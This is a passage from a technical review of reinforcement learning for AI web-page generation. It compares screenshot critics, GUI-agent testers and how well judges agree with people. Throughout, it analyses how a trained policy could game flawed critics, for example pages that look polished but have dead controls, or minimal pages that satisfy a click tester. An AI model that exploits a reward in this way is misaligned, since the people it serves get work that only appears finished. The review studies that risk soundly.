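Real critics are probably less noisy than this in some respects. Many give round numbers, so ties are common, and the rule rejects ties. Errors that all versions share also don't affect which one wins. But if the critic consistently overrates some feature, repeated attempts cause another problem by giving the policy more chances to produce that feature. Suppose one attempt in ten replaces a plain, working date field with a handsome one that does nothing. If the critic scores the handsome one higher, the policy has a good chance of producing it within ten attempts, and the rule then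 keeps it.

The rollout also omits discarded attempts, so the update never lowers their probability and treats the accepted revision as if the policy had written it on the first try. In the preprint, Li and colleagues acknowledged that the rule might reduce exploration on difficult tasks and that sensitivity to prompt wording could bias training.

ReLook also reports that the trained model's scores kept rising over eight compulsory rounds of revision, while the untrained model's scores fell. This result is weaker than it looks because the scores came from the critic used in training. Also, if the acceptance rule was active during the test, the trained model's scores could not have fallen.

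### What each component added

The main results come from ArtifactsBench, a collection of 1,825 requests for web pages, games, vector drawings and simulations. Its Lite version has 300 of them. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had no part in the training, scored the pages from 0 to 100. The researchers relied on the benchmark's own comparison of such judges with human experts. The table shows the scores for Qwen2.5-7B as they added components:

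| Configuration | ArtifactsBench-Lite |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.59 |
| Visual reward | 24.89 |
| Visual reward and render gate | 25.84 |
| The same with Forced Optimization, one attempt per round | 26.98 |
| The same with Forced Optimization, up to ten attempts | 27.88 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 33.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39.64, so the trained model was still well behind much larger ones.

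The visual reward added 3.30 points and Forced Optimization added 2.04, although Li and colleagues write that Forced Optimization had the largest effect. The version with one attempt per round is the better test of the rule, because it removes most of the opportunity to pick a lucky score. An independent judge still scored it 1.14 points higher, more than half of the 2.04-point gain, so lucky scores don't explain all of the rule's benefit.

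The value of the advice can't be determined from the table. The researchers also report the score of 24.89 for Web-RL, a comparison system that uses the visual reward but never revises. The full system does revise, so revision rounds must enter at one of the later steps, and the gain at that step combines the effect of the advice with that of the render gate or of Forced Optimization. A clearly labelled experiment with revisions but without the acceptance rule would have isolated the effect of the advice.

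### Working without the critic

The researchers designed ReLook so that the finished model could run without the critic. The model then edits its own page up to three times, with no screenshots. This took 18 seconds per request on average, against 123 seconds with the critic. They describe the result as keeping most of the gains, which is true for some kinds of page:

| Policy and test | Untrained | Visual reward, no revision | ReLook without critic | ReLook with critic |
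|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Lite | 21.59 | 24.89 | 25.44 | 27.88 |
| Qwen, games | 20.62 | 22.14 | 23.05 | 26.72 |
| Qwen, vector drawings | 17.70 | 18.87 | 18.92 | 20.92 |
| Qwen, simulations | 18.61 | 18.82 | 22.15 | 26.36 |
| Llama, Lite | 21.04 | 21.67 | 22.32 | 23.08 |

Without the critic, Qwen kept 61% of its total gain on the Lite set, but only 40% on games and 38% on vector drawings. Llama kept at least 60% on every part of the benchmark, although its total gains were mostly smaller.

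These percentages overstate the benefit of self-editing because they include gains from the visual reward. On the Lite set, Qwen scored 2.99 points above the system that never revises when it had the critic and 0.55 points above it without the critic, so self-editing kept about 18% of the gain. For Llama, the figure was 46%. The critic's comments evidently carried information about the rendered page that Qwen couldn't infer from the code.

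### Tests that don't depend on a visual judge

In a small blind study, five people ran pages from the Qwen model trained with ReLook and from the untrained model. Over 100 tasks, the majority preferred the ReLook page 50 times, saw no difference 30 times and preferred the untrained model's page 20 times. This is the best evidence that the training improved real quality, because a split of 50 to 20 is very unlikely to be chance and the annotators could use the pages as well as look at them. But the study didn't compare ReLook with the plain visual reward, so it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between the two.

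The researchers also ran two benchmarks with executable tests. FullStack-Bench-Html uses unit tests, and Web-Bench runs end-to-end tests on 50 projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. No critic was available to the policy in either. The figures are percentages of tests or tasks passed:

| Policy and benchmark | Untrained | Visual reward, no revision | ReLook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, FullStack-Bench-Html | 65.00 | 63.25 | 67.50 |
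| Llama, FullStack-Bench-Html | 57.50 | 61.75 | 63.75 |
| Qwen, Web-Bench | 3.00 | 3.48 | 4.20 |
| Llama, Web-Bench | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.90 |

The visual reward alone raised Qwen's score on ArtifactsBench-Lite by 3.30 points but lowered its pass rate on the unit tests by 1.75 points. We would expect this if the policy had learned to make pages that look better but work less well. The evidence is weak, though, because the same reward raised Llama's pass rate by 4.25 points, Qwen's result on Web-Bench rose slightly, and Li and colleagues report averages of three runs without their spread.

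ReLook also reports results on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems with no visual side. The score fell from 0.213 for the original Qwen model to 0.198 for ReLook, which the paper calls competitive. The drop is small, but the result gives no sign that training on web pages helps with other code.

### Better critics

The revised paper repeats the training with newer critics from the Qwen3-VL family:

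| Critic | ArtifactsBench-Lite | FullStack-Bench-Html | Web-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.88 | 67.50 | 4.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.96 | 68.75 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.95 | 72.50 | 8.35 |

The newer critic with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the older one with 72 billion, so size alone is a poor guide to a critic's usefulness. The 32-billion version brought the policy close to GPT-4o's score on the Lite set. Part of that gain could come from better advice during the test. But the policy was tested on the two executable benchmarks without a critic, and its scores rose there too, so the better critic must have improved the training.

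The starting point of these runs is somewhat unclear, because Li and colleagues name the ReLook version of Qwen as the base policy. If they started from a model already trained with ReLook, the extra training would explain some of the improvement.

### What forty training steps can show

Each run lasted at most 40 steps with a batch size of 256. A step took 80 minutes on 64 GPUs, half of which ran the critic, so a full run needed about 53 hours. The training set came from a collection of 3,000 tasks, from which the researchers removed any that closely resembled the test requests.

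ReLook's 40 training steps are enough to show that a visual reward can improve a small model, as rated by a second judge and human annotators. They provide little evidence about whether the model would exploit the critic over a longer run. If the policy rarely triggers a flaw in the critic at first, exploiting that flaw may take many more updates to become its dominant behavior. The learning rate also shrinks towards the end of the schedule, so the last steps change the policy less than the earlier ones.

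The published training curve shows the average reward on held-out tasks, which could have kept rising even if the policy had begun to exploit the critic. Detecting this would have required a second measure, such as unit tests or human ratings, at several points during training. Li and colleagues report such measures only for finished models.

The small size of the policies also limits the conclusions. A 7-billion-parameter model that passes 4% of the tasks in Web-Bench can raise its score in many legitimate ways, such as writing pages that render. A stronger policy has already made those improvements, so more of the reward it can still gain may come from flaws in the critic. The paper includes one run with a different base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which reached 35.83 on the Lite set, but without that model's score before training, ReLook's effect on it is unknown.

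### The same kind of advice without reinforcement learning

Sansford and colleagues at Amazon tested how much a critic's advice helps when it isn't part of a reward. Their visual critic, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, sees the request and a screenshot but not the code. A second critic, which reads the code, turns the visual comments into instructions for the next version. After three cycles, the system returns the version that an automatic evaluator scored highest.

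The evaluator gives four marks from 1 to 10, two for the screenshot and two for the code, and averages them. On 200 pairs of pages, it agreed with the human voter's choice in 69.5% of cases, disagreed in 22% and gave a draw in the rest. The table shows average scores on 600 real requests, with a 14-billion-parameter model writing the code:

| Version | Score | Gain | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
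| First draft | 5.24 | | 2,571 |
| Revised without any critic | 5.32 | 1.5% | 7,209 |
| After one cycle with the critics | 5.56 | 6.2% | 15,067 |
| After three cycles | 5.69 | 8.7% | 45,808 |
| Highest-scoring version of each page | 6.17 | 17.8% | 23,662 |
| Fine-tuned model, one draft | 5.47 | 4.4% | 2,583 |

One cycle with the critics gained about four times as much as a revision without them, which is good evidence that the advice itself helps. The study's headline figure of 17.8% is harder to interpret. The evaluator that selected the best version also scored it, so lucky scores inflate the result, as in Forced Optimization. Roughly half of the gain appears only at this selection step. Some of that half is real, because revisions sometimes make a page worse and selection then keeps the earlier version. A second evaluator could have separated the real gain from the inflation.

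This also affects the finding that fine-tuning kept 25% of the gain. The researchers took the highest-scoring pages for 1,200 other requests and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to teach the code model to write such pages in one attempt. The fine-tuned model kept about half of the gain measured at the third cycle, where no selection takes place. It used almost no extra tokens, whereas three cycles used 18 times as many tokens as a first draft.

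Three cycles raised the 14-billion-parameter model's appearance score by 10.4% but lowered its code-quality score by 3.2%. Both scores rose for two stronger models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Sonnet. Sonnet improved by 6.1% over three cycles even though it was both the author and the critic. But Qwen3-VL-8B got worse at redrawing charts when it relied on its own criticism, so self-criticism may need a fairly capable model.

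Sansford and colleagues told the code model to avoid pop-ups and to keep all content visible at once, including the effects of any interactive element, which suits a critic that sees one screenshot. A booking page written to these instructions would show its calendar always open, so the study doesn't test whether such a critic can help with a calendar that opens only on a click.

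## Rewards from agents that click through the page

A screenshot records one state of a page, but whether the page works depends on how one state leads to the next. Testing a date field that should open a calendar requires clicking on it, because even a much stronger critic couldn't tell from a screenshot alone whether the field works.

A site's screenshot score can differ widely from its score when an agent tries to use it. In *WebGen-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a generated site for distributing donated food that scored 5 out of 5 on its screenshot. When a GUI agent tried to use the site, it reached a blank page, and the site scored 1 out of 5 on that test.

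### One test, step by step

A GUI agent repeatedly plans an action, performs it and observes the result until it can check the stated condition. In *WebUIProof*, a program takes a screenshot, then uses the page's DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, to find and number the elements that a user could click or fill in. A vision-language model then picks one action, such as clicking element 3, and the program carries it out. After at most 15 steps, the model reports full, partial or no completion.

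Suppose the hotel's site also sells bathrobes for €60 each, and the test is whether the cart survives a reload:

| Stage | What should happen | How the tester can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent decides to add two bathrobes, reload and read the total | It leaves out the reload and tests something easier |
| Act | It clicks "Add to cart" twice | It clicks the wrong element |
| Observe | It sees the cart counter change to 2 | It looks before the counter updates |
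| Act | It reloads the page | It has no reload action, or it runs out of steps |
| Check | It compares the total with €120 | It accepts €60 because some total is there |

Some of these mistakes make the tester fail a working page, and others make it pass a broken one. A wrong click mostly adds noise to the reward, although a tester that regularly misses small buttons will teach the policy to write large ones. Skipping the reload is more dangerous because the policy can then earn the full reward without writing code to save the cart. The actions that *WebUIProof* lists for its agent don't include a reload, so the agent couldn't run this test directly.

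Checking that something changed is also easier than checking that the right thing changed. *WebVIA* (2025) trains an agent on screenshots from before and after an action, with labels for whether a meaningful change occurred. A cart total that jumps from €0 to €600 would count as a meaningful change even if the correct total were different.

Giving the agent more steps removes only some of the errors. When *WebUIProof* raised the limit from 5 steps to 15, agreement with human labels rose from 80% to 86.7% and the timeouts disappeared. But cases where the agent couldn't find the right element rose from 3.3% to 9%, probably because some tests that had timed out now failed at a later step.

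### WebGen-Agent: two scores at each step

WebGen-Agent builds a website in up to 20 steps. At each step, a coding model edits the files, and a program installs the site and starts it. If there are no errors, Qwen2.5-VL-32B receives a screenshot of the landing page and returns a description, suggestions and a score from 0 to 5. The coding model then either improves the appearance or sends the site to a GUI agent for testing, which produces a second score from 1 to 5 and more suggestions. At the end, the system keeps the version with the highest GUI score and uses the screenshot score to break ties.

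Lu and colleagues evaluate it on WebGen-Bench, which has 101 requests for websites and 647 test cases that a GUI agent carries out. Accuracy is the share of tests passed, with half credit for partial passes. GPT-4o separately rates appearance from 0 to 5.

The two kinds of feedback had different effects when used only as advice, without training. With DeepSeek-V3 as the coding model, screenshot feedback raised the appearance score from 3.0 to 3.6 but accuracy only from 45.9% to 46.6%. Adding GUI tests raised accuracy to 49.9%, while the appearance score fell to 3.4. The rules for returning to earlier versions and keeping the best one raised accuracy to 52.6% and the appearance score to 3.8.

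For training, Lu and colleagues add the two scores to get a reward for each step. Their version of GRPO, Step-GRPO, compares all the steps of five rollouts for the same request. Here is how it would work with just two rollouts and invented scores:

| Rollout and step | Screenshot | GUI test | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 3 | 0 (no test) | 3 | −1.32 |
| A, step 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
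| A, step 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | +0.88 |
| B, step 1 | 4 | 0 (no test) | 4 | −0.88 |
| B, step 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | +1.32 |

Under ReLook's averaged reward, a poor first draft could make every part of the rollout less likely, whereas Step-GRPO lowers the probability of only the weak drafts. Requesting a test also never lowers a step's reward, since an untested step gets 0 and one that fails its test badly still gets 1. The policy therefore has no incentive to stop requesting tests, unlike under ReLook's penalty.

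However, the scores measure the whole site, not the latest edit. If rollout B's next edit lowered the reward from 9 to 8, the edit would still have an above-average reward, and training would reinforce it.

### What the step rewards achieved

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 700 rollouts by DeepSeek-V3. They then trained it on 500 requests, without a KL penalty:

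| Training | Accuracy (%) | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.9 | 3.4 |
| Plus GRPO with one reward per rollout | 42.5 | 3.5 |
| Plus Step-GRPO, screenshot score only | 40.2 | 3.5 |
| Plus Step-GRPO, GUI score only | 40.4 | 3.4 |
| Plus Step-GRPO, both scores | 45.4 | 3.7 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning added 6.5 points of accuracy, and a second policy, Qwen3-8B, gained 4.8. The gains from either score alone are too small to interpret, because with 647 tests the sampling error is about two points on each figure. The data therefore can't show whether the GUI score alone improves accuracy more than the screenshot score alone.

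Training with both scores in the reward improved how the 7B policy's sites worked more than how they looked. Its pass rate rose from 23.5% to 30.7% on functional tests, but only from 67.6% to 69.3% on design tests.

### The manual check of the scores

Lu and colleagues had human annotators check each score against the screenshot or the record of the GUI test and correct it if it was wrong. The annotators accepted 93% to 96% of the screenshot scores and 89% to 93% of the GUI scores. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL-32B with GPT-4o raised these rates by only about one percentage point.

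These figures probably overstate how reliable the reward is. Annotators who see a score first may be inclined to accept it. They also judged from the same evidence as the model, so if the GUI agent never reloaded the page, they could accept a high score for a site that loses its cart on reload. The sites came from four large coding models that had not trained on these scores, and a policy in training might produce errors that those models rarely make.

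WebGen-Agent also has the coding model write the instructions for the GUI agent, so during training the policy helps write the tests that determine its reward. Human raters found that 98.3% of the instructions covered at least three quarters of the requirements, but this check again used the four large models. WebGen-Agent applies the training update only to the code edits, which removes the most direct way for the policy to learn to write easy tests.

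The paper is also inconsistent about the grader, which is the coding model in the main text but the separate vision-language model in the appendix. The printed prompt tells the grader to mark a test as passed if the test reveals a flaw, which is presumably a mistake. The reward uses the numerical grade, whose scale runs in the right direction.

### WebUIProof and VisRL

*WebUIProof* has 219 tasks with about 3,000 tests. The tasks include 149 general pages, such as dashboards, shops and games, and 70 interactive 3D simulations. Each task comes with a detailed specification, and its tests exercise 97% of the required elements. The free-form test requests from WebGen-Bench covered only 31% by the same measure.

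The researchers' method for training policies, VisRL, uses the same kind of GUI agent. Its reward weights the visual score at 0.6, the share of successful interactions at 0.3 and properties of the code at 0.1. With these weights, looks can outweigh function. For example, a polished booking page with a broken date field might score 0.9 for appearance and pass half of its interactions, while a plain page scores 0.6 and passes them all. The first two terms would then total 0.69 for the polished page and 0.66 for the plain one.

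The visual score doesn't correct for this. Its rubric gives up to two of five points for showing components such as buttons, forms and charts, so the dead date field can raise the score.

The table compares VisRL with a reward based on the visual score alone. Accuracy counts pages that fail to build as failures, and the last column divides it by the share of pages that did build:

| Policy and training | Build failures (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy among pages that build (%) |
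|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised | 56.25 | 26.08 | 59.6 |
| Plus vision-only reward | 41.42 | 38.79 | 66.2 |
| Plus VisRL | 36.10 | 41.80 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B, supervised | 58.71 | 23.80 | 57.6 |
| Plus vision-only reward | 51.44 | 27.06 | 55.7 |
| Plus VisRL | 40.22 | 33.43 | 55.9 |

For Qwen, the visual reward alone produced 12.7 of the 15.7 points gained. The interaction tests added the other 3.0 points, but pages that built were no more likely to pass their tests. The same holds for MiMo. On the 3D tasks, where all of Qwen's pages built, the interaction tests added only 0.9 points (from 36.47% to 37.38%). Similarly, Chi and colleagues' interaction-based reward model reduced build failures without a clear gain in quality. However, the extra pages that built may have been for harder requests, which would hide some improvement.

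The comparison is even less certain because VisRL generates three candidate pages for each request and trains only on the one with the highest reward. With one candidate, accuracy was 36.76%, below the vision-only result. The researchers don't specify how many candidates the vision-only run used, so part of the 3.0-point difference could come from sampling.

### Why interaction tests alone lead to minimal pages

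An appendix reports results for policies trained on each part of the reward separately. The policy trained only on the vision reward produced attractive pages that worked poorly. The one trained only on interaction tests had the highest interaction success, but its pages were visually simple. The one trained only on the code-based reward produced pages that built successfully but neither looked good nor had working controls. Training on all three parts together gave the most balanced result.

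The tester's design explains why minimal pages score so well. During training, a program lists the interactive elements on the page and a vision model proposes actions for them, without any prepared tests. An action succeeds if the expected text appears or elements on the page change, and fails if there is an error or no visible change. The score is the fraction of attempted actions that succeed.

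A booking page where four of five controls work therefore scores 0.8, while a page whose only control is a working button scores 1.0. The score doesn't penalise a missing date field, because the tester bases its actions on the page instead of the hotel's request. A "Book" button that only changes its label to "Booked!" would also pass.

When the researchers moved weight from the visual score to the interaction tests, the share of pages on which every interaction succeeded rose from about 0.28 to 0.37, and the share that built successfully rose from about 0.58 to 0.64. With the most weight on vision, the visual score reached about 0.70. These measures closely match the parts of the reward, so they show that the policy responds to the weights, but not which weights give people the best pages.

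### How often people agreed with the tester

The researchers compared the GUI agent's verdicts (full, partial or no completion) with human judgements for 100 samples from each of three models:

| Model that wrote the pages | Agreement | Off by one level | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 15 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained with VisRL | 85 | 10 | 5 |

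The trained model had five of the nine complete reversals, the most of the three models. In these, one side judged the task fully complete and the other judged it not complete at all. We might see this if the policy had learned to satisfy a GUI agent without satisfying people. But if the nine reversals were distributed randomly among the three models, the trained model would get five or more about 14% of the time. The researchers also don't report the direction of the reversals, and only those where the GUI agent was the more lenient side would suggest exploitation.

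### WebGen-R1: a reward that never clicks

Jiang and colleagues decided against GUI agents in training, on the grounds that they are too expensive and that their mistakes make the reward noisy. In WebGen-R1, the policy fills in a tested template for a React site, and the reward is

R = visual score (0–5) + 0.1 × (1 if the logs contain no errors) + 0.1 × (1 if the answer includes its reasoning in the required format)

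Function contributes at most 0.1 out of 5.2 directly. A date field without a script produces no error, so it doesn't lose even that.

The results on WebGen-Bench are impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model, but uneven:

| Training | Sites that render (%) | Functional success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.56 | 1.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.69 | 20.08 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 95.89 | 29.21 |

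If both percentages refer to all generated sites, reinforcement learning made 65 more of every 100 sites render, but only 9 more work. This suggests that training with this reward was much better at producing sites that load than sites that work. Training didn't necessarily damage any sites, because some of those that didn't render before were probably for harder requests.

A comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests the same. WebGen-R1 scores slightly higher on appearance (3.94 against 3.90) and comes fairly close on design tests (55% against 63%), but it passes far fewer functional tests (16% against 46%).

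### Overlap between training and evaluation

ReLook used one judge for training and another for the final evaluation. WebGen-Agent, VisRL and WebGen-R1 differ in how far they follow that practice:

| System | Judge in training | Functional tester in evaluation | Appearance judge in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-4o |
| VisRL | not clearly named | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o-mini, in the appendix |
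| WebGen-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

A judge that had no part in training measured WebGen-Agent's gain in appearance, from 3.4 to 3.7. The measure of its accuracy gain is less independent of training, although the benchmark's tests were fixed in advance. VisRL's evaluation also uses prepared tests with stated conditions, while its training accepts almost any visible change, so a policy that learned only to make things move would not automatically pass. But both testers find elements and act on them in similar ways, so they may miss the same faults. WebGen-R1's record appearance score is the weakest of these results, because GPT-4o both gave the score and supplied most of the training reward. Its functional score is more trustworthy, because training involved no clicking.

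### The cost of clicking

Lu and colleagues report that training took more than 24 hours on 16 A800 GPUs. That is at least 9 GPU-minutes for each of the 2,500 rollouts, including writing the code and updating the policy. VisRL processes 24 requests with three candidates each in 15 to 30 minutes on four H100s, or about 1 to 2 GPU-minutes per candidate. That figure appears to exclude the vision model, because the policy and its training occupied all four GPUs.

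A reward based on screenshots doesn't always take less compute than one from an agent that clicks through the page. ReLook used between 2.5 and 20 GPU-minutes per rollout, depending on whether its batch size counts requests or rollouts. The number of revisions and the size of the critic may affect compute as much as the clicking does.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how much compute each rollout takes, but the scale of their training makes their objection to GUI agents understandable. They ran 400 steps with a batch size of 256, which is about 100,000 rollouts if the batch counts rollouts. That many would take their eight GPUs about 80 days at WebGen-Agent's rate, or one to two weeks at VisRL's rate, not counting the vision model.

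Rollouts that use less compute also allow larger groups. When Jiang and colleagues raised the group size from 2 to 32, functional success rose from 22.4% to 34.8%, even though their reward did not involve clicking on the page. No experiment has compared click-based rewards with larger groups at equal compute, so it is unclear whether a developer should use extra compute for better tests or for more samples.

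Another option is to test pages before training instead of during it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. To train a specialist in web development, the Qwen team rendered code samples in a browser, and a vision-language model judged the screenshots against a checklist of layout, completeness and quality. The team discarded samples that failed and used browser automation to check how the interactive elements behaved. They later distilled this specialist and several others into a single model.

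This pipeline uses the tests to select training examples, not to supply a reward. A lenient test still lets broken pages into the data, and the model may imitate them. But the model doesn't receive a score after each attempt, so it has much less opportunity to search for whatever the tester overlooks.

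## How far critics agree with people, and what that agreement shows

A critic's scores are useful as a reward only if they roughly match people's judgments of the same pages. To check this, researchers ask people to judge a sample of pages and count how often the critic agrees. Published figures range from about 50% to over 90%, partly because they measure different things.

### Measures of agreement

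*Pairwise agreement* is the share of page pairs in which the critic and people prefer the same page. If ties are impossible, guessing gives 50%.

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two rankings agree, such as a ranking of models by the critic's average score and one by people's votes. Spearman's version is 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

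*Pass-or-fail agreement* is the share of stated conditions, such as "the calendar opens", on which the critic and people give the same verdict. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. Suppose 90 of 100 booking pages have a working date field. A critic that passes every page agrees with people 90% of the time, although it has found none of the ten faults. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

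Chance agreement is the agreement the two sides would reach if each kept its own proportions of passes and fails but assigned them at random. It is also 90% for the critic that passes everything, so κ is 0. If both sides pass about half of the cases, chance agreement is about 50%. This was the case in the *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, where a model judge and people agreed on 70.8% of verdicts. A correction closely related to κ reduces this to 0.41.

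Kappa still doesn't separate the two kinds of error. The *false-positive rate*, the share of bad pages that the critic accepts, is 100% in the date-field example. This rate matters most for training because a policy can earn rewards for any bad page the critic accepts.

### Ranking models well and single pages badly

Suppose models A and B each write pages for 100 requests, and people prefer A's page 70 times. The critic gets 30% of the pairs wrong, at random:

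| | Critic prefers A | Critic prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| People prefer B | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The critic still puts A first, so it ranks the models correctly despite 30 wrong verdicts. A critic that always chose A without looking at the pages would produce the same ranking and agree with people just as often.

Someone choosing between the two models needs only their ranking. GRPO depends on the critic's individual verdicts. All the pages in a group come from the same policy, so knowing which model is generally better doesn't help.

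### The human study behind ArtifactsBench

ReLook's developers relied on ArtifactsBench both for test requests and for evidence that its judges agree with people. In *ArtifactsBench*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) took 280 randomly chosen requests and the pages six models had written for them. Several experienced front-end engineers (the paper doesn't say how many) scored the pages in random order without seeing the judge's scores, and their median score became the human score. Six pages per request make 15 pairs, or 4,200 pairs across all the requests if none are missing.

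Each judge received the request, the model's answer with its code, a checklist written for that task, and screenshots. Pairwise agreement with the engineers varied widely between judges:

| Judge | One screenshot | Three screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.08% | 71.34% |
| o4-mini | 76.25% | 79.41% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.10% | 90.95% |

Gemini needed both kinds of evidence. It reached 79.06% without screenshots and 74.94% with screenshots but no code.

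The researchers also compared their ranking of models with that of WebDev Arena, a public site where people could use the generated applications and vote on them, as LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes. The two rankings matched at 94.4% on normalised Footrule, which adds up how many places each model moves between the rankings, divides by the largest possible total and subtracts the result from 1. For example, twelve models with two pairs of neighbours swapped would score 94.4%.

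Qwen and Gemini put the models in largely the same order, even though Qwen misjudged 29% of pairs and Gemini only 9%. This is the same pattern as in the example with models A and B. The average scores of the models in the benchmark also range widely, from about 26 to 57, so much of the order is easy to get right.

The ReLook preprint describes this study differently:

| | ReLook preprint | ArtifactsBench |
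|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the human study | 200 | 280 |
| Raters | three per task | "multiple" |
| Agreement of Gemini-2.5-Pro | over 90% | 90.95% |
| Agreement of Qwen2.5-VL-72B | over 90% | 71.34% |
| Kappa | above 0.85, between judges and people | at least 0.8, among people preparing checklists |
| Match with WebDev Arena | Spearman 0.87 (Gemini) and 0.83 (Qwen) | 94.4% normalised Footrule |

The right-hand column follows the main text of *ArtifactsBench*. The differences are surprising because the two papers share several authors. The difference for Qwen matters most, because Li and colleagues used it as ReLook's critic during training. Even 71.34% may be too high for that role, since it was measured with a checklist for each task, while the preprint describes a single fixed rubric. The mistake about Qwen doesn't affect ReLook's final evaluation, which used Gemini.

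### WebDevJudge

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report much lower figures for the same two judges in *WebDevJudge*, a benchmark for judges built from WebDev Arena votes. They first measured how often people agree by having two experts judge 100 of the pairs again. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs and with the original voters on only 53%. Most of the disagreement involved ties, and without ties the figures were 91.3% and 77.4%.

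Annotators then used a *rubric tree*, which breaks a request into yes-or-no checks of its intention, static quality and behaviour. This raised agreement between annotators to about 90%. The finished benchmark has 654 pairs, 109 of them ties.

| Judge | Both pages in one call | Each page scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.34% | 60.86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.36% | 50.00% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.75% | 50.31% |
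| GUI agent with the full rubric | | 60.55% |
| Human experts | 84.56% | |

GPT-4.1 was the best of 17 models but still fell 14 points short of the human experts. When Qwen scored pages separately, as it did in ReLook, it did only slightly better than the 42% a judge would score by always giving the most common answer. Judges were considerably better at scoring single pages when they used yes-or-no checks instead of five-point scales.

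Gemini's agreement with people was 91% in ArtifactsBench and 66% in WebDevJudge. WebDevJudge counts ties, supplies one screenshot instead of three, and uses general criteria instead of a checklist for each task. The pages in each pair may also be closer in quality. No experiment separates the effects of these differences, so an agreement figure from one set-up can't be applied to another, even for the same model.

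The screenshots made little difference. GPT-4.1's pairwise agreement fell from 70.34% to 69.57% without the screenshots and to 60.55% without the code. The other four multimodal judges in this test also lost more without the code. A single screenshot taken before anyone interacts with the page may add little to the code. In *WebVR* (2026), where models recreate a page from a video, judges that saw only a video agreed with five design experts slightly more often (79.30% on average) than those that saw only code (76.70%). Judges that saw both agreed most often. Judges that read only the code sometimes gave high scores to pages that rendered blank.

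### The kinds of mistake that judges make

Averages hide what the mistakes are, and *WebDevJudge* examines three kinds.

Judges' verdicts depend partly on the order in which they see the pages. When the researchers swapped the two pages, GPT-4.1 kept its verdict in 83% of cases. In most of the others, it chose whichever page came second, despite instructions to ignore the order. DeepSeek-V3 tended to favour the first page when it judged without set criteria. If a training program shuffles the order of the pages, this bias acts like noise and doesn't favour any particular kind of page.

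Judges also take requests too literally. One requirement asked for a row of stars to rate "Demonstration", and the page had the same row under the label "Presentation". People accepted it, as the instructions said they should, but both a language model and a GUI agent rejected it. A policy rewarded by such judgments would learn to copy the wording of the request.

The third kind is about whether things work. The researchers wrote 502 tests, each asking whether a certain task is possible on a certain page. In the table, the last column follows from the precision, recall and accuracy that they published:

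| Judge | Accuracy | Possible tasks rejected | Impossible tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 75.1% | 10% | about 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 73.7% | 6.5% | about 51% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 75.1% | 30% | about 19% |

GPT-4.1 and the GUI agent UI-TARS-1.5 are equally accurate, but they would make very different rewards. GPT-4.1 often judges that a date field works because the code for it is present, so a policy could earn rewards with plausible code that does nothing. The GUI agent mostly errs by failing to navigate pages that work, which wastes good rollouts and favours pages that are easy to navigate.

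Combining the two judges improved agreement by little more than one point. The researchers accepted a behaviour if either judge accepted it, so a working page that confused the agent could still pass. In training, the same rule would also reward a page that fooled either judge.

### Newer judges and shared rubrics

Several benchmarks from 2026 report higher agreement, mostly where people and judges apply the same detailed criteria. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a judge matched the human verdict on 83.47% of 726 pass-or-fail criteria. It also matched the human choice in 13 of 15 comparisons between pages, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 60% to 98%.

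*PrismaCoder* shows how much agreement depends on the scoring criteria. In that study, people and three recent model judges, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, scored 100 samples of visual code. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for numerical scores. Alpha was between 0.30 and 0.51 when everyone gave one overall score, and between 0.86 and 0.92 when everyone used a detailed rubric.

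Newer judges still agree rather poorly with people about overall quality. The rubric improves agreement a great deal, but that agreement mainly shows that judges and people apply the rubric in the same way. Both will miss any fault the rubric leaves out, such as a shopping cart that empties when the page reloads.

Besides using a rubric, a judge can split up a judgement by giving separate marks for several qualities. Sansford and colleagues found that a judge doing this agreed with human votes 43.3% more often than one giving a single mark from 1 to 10. Some of this gain is due to fewer draws, since two pages often get the same mark on a coarse scale.

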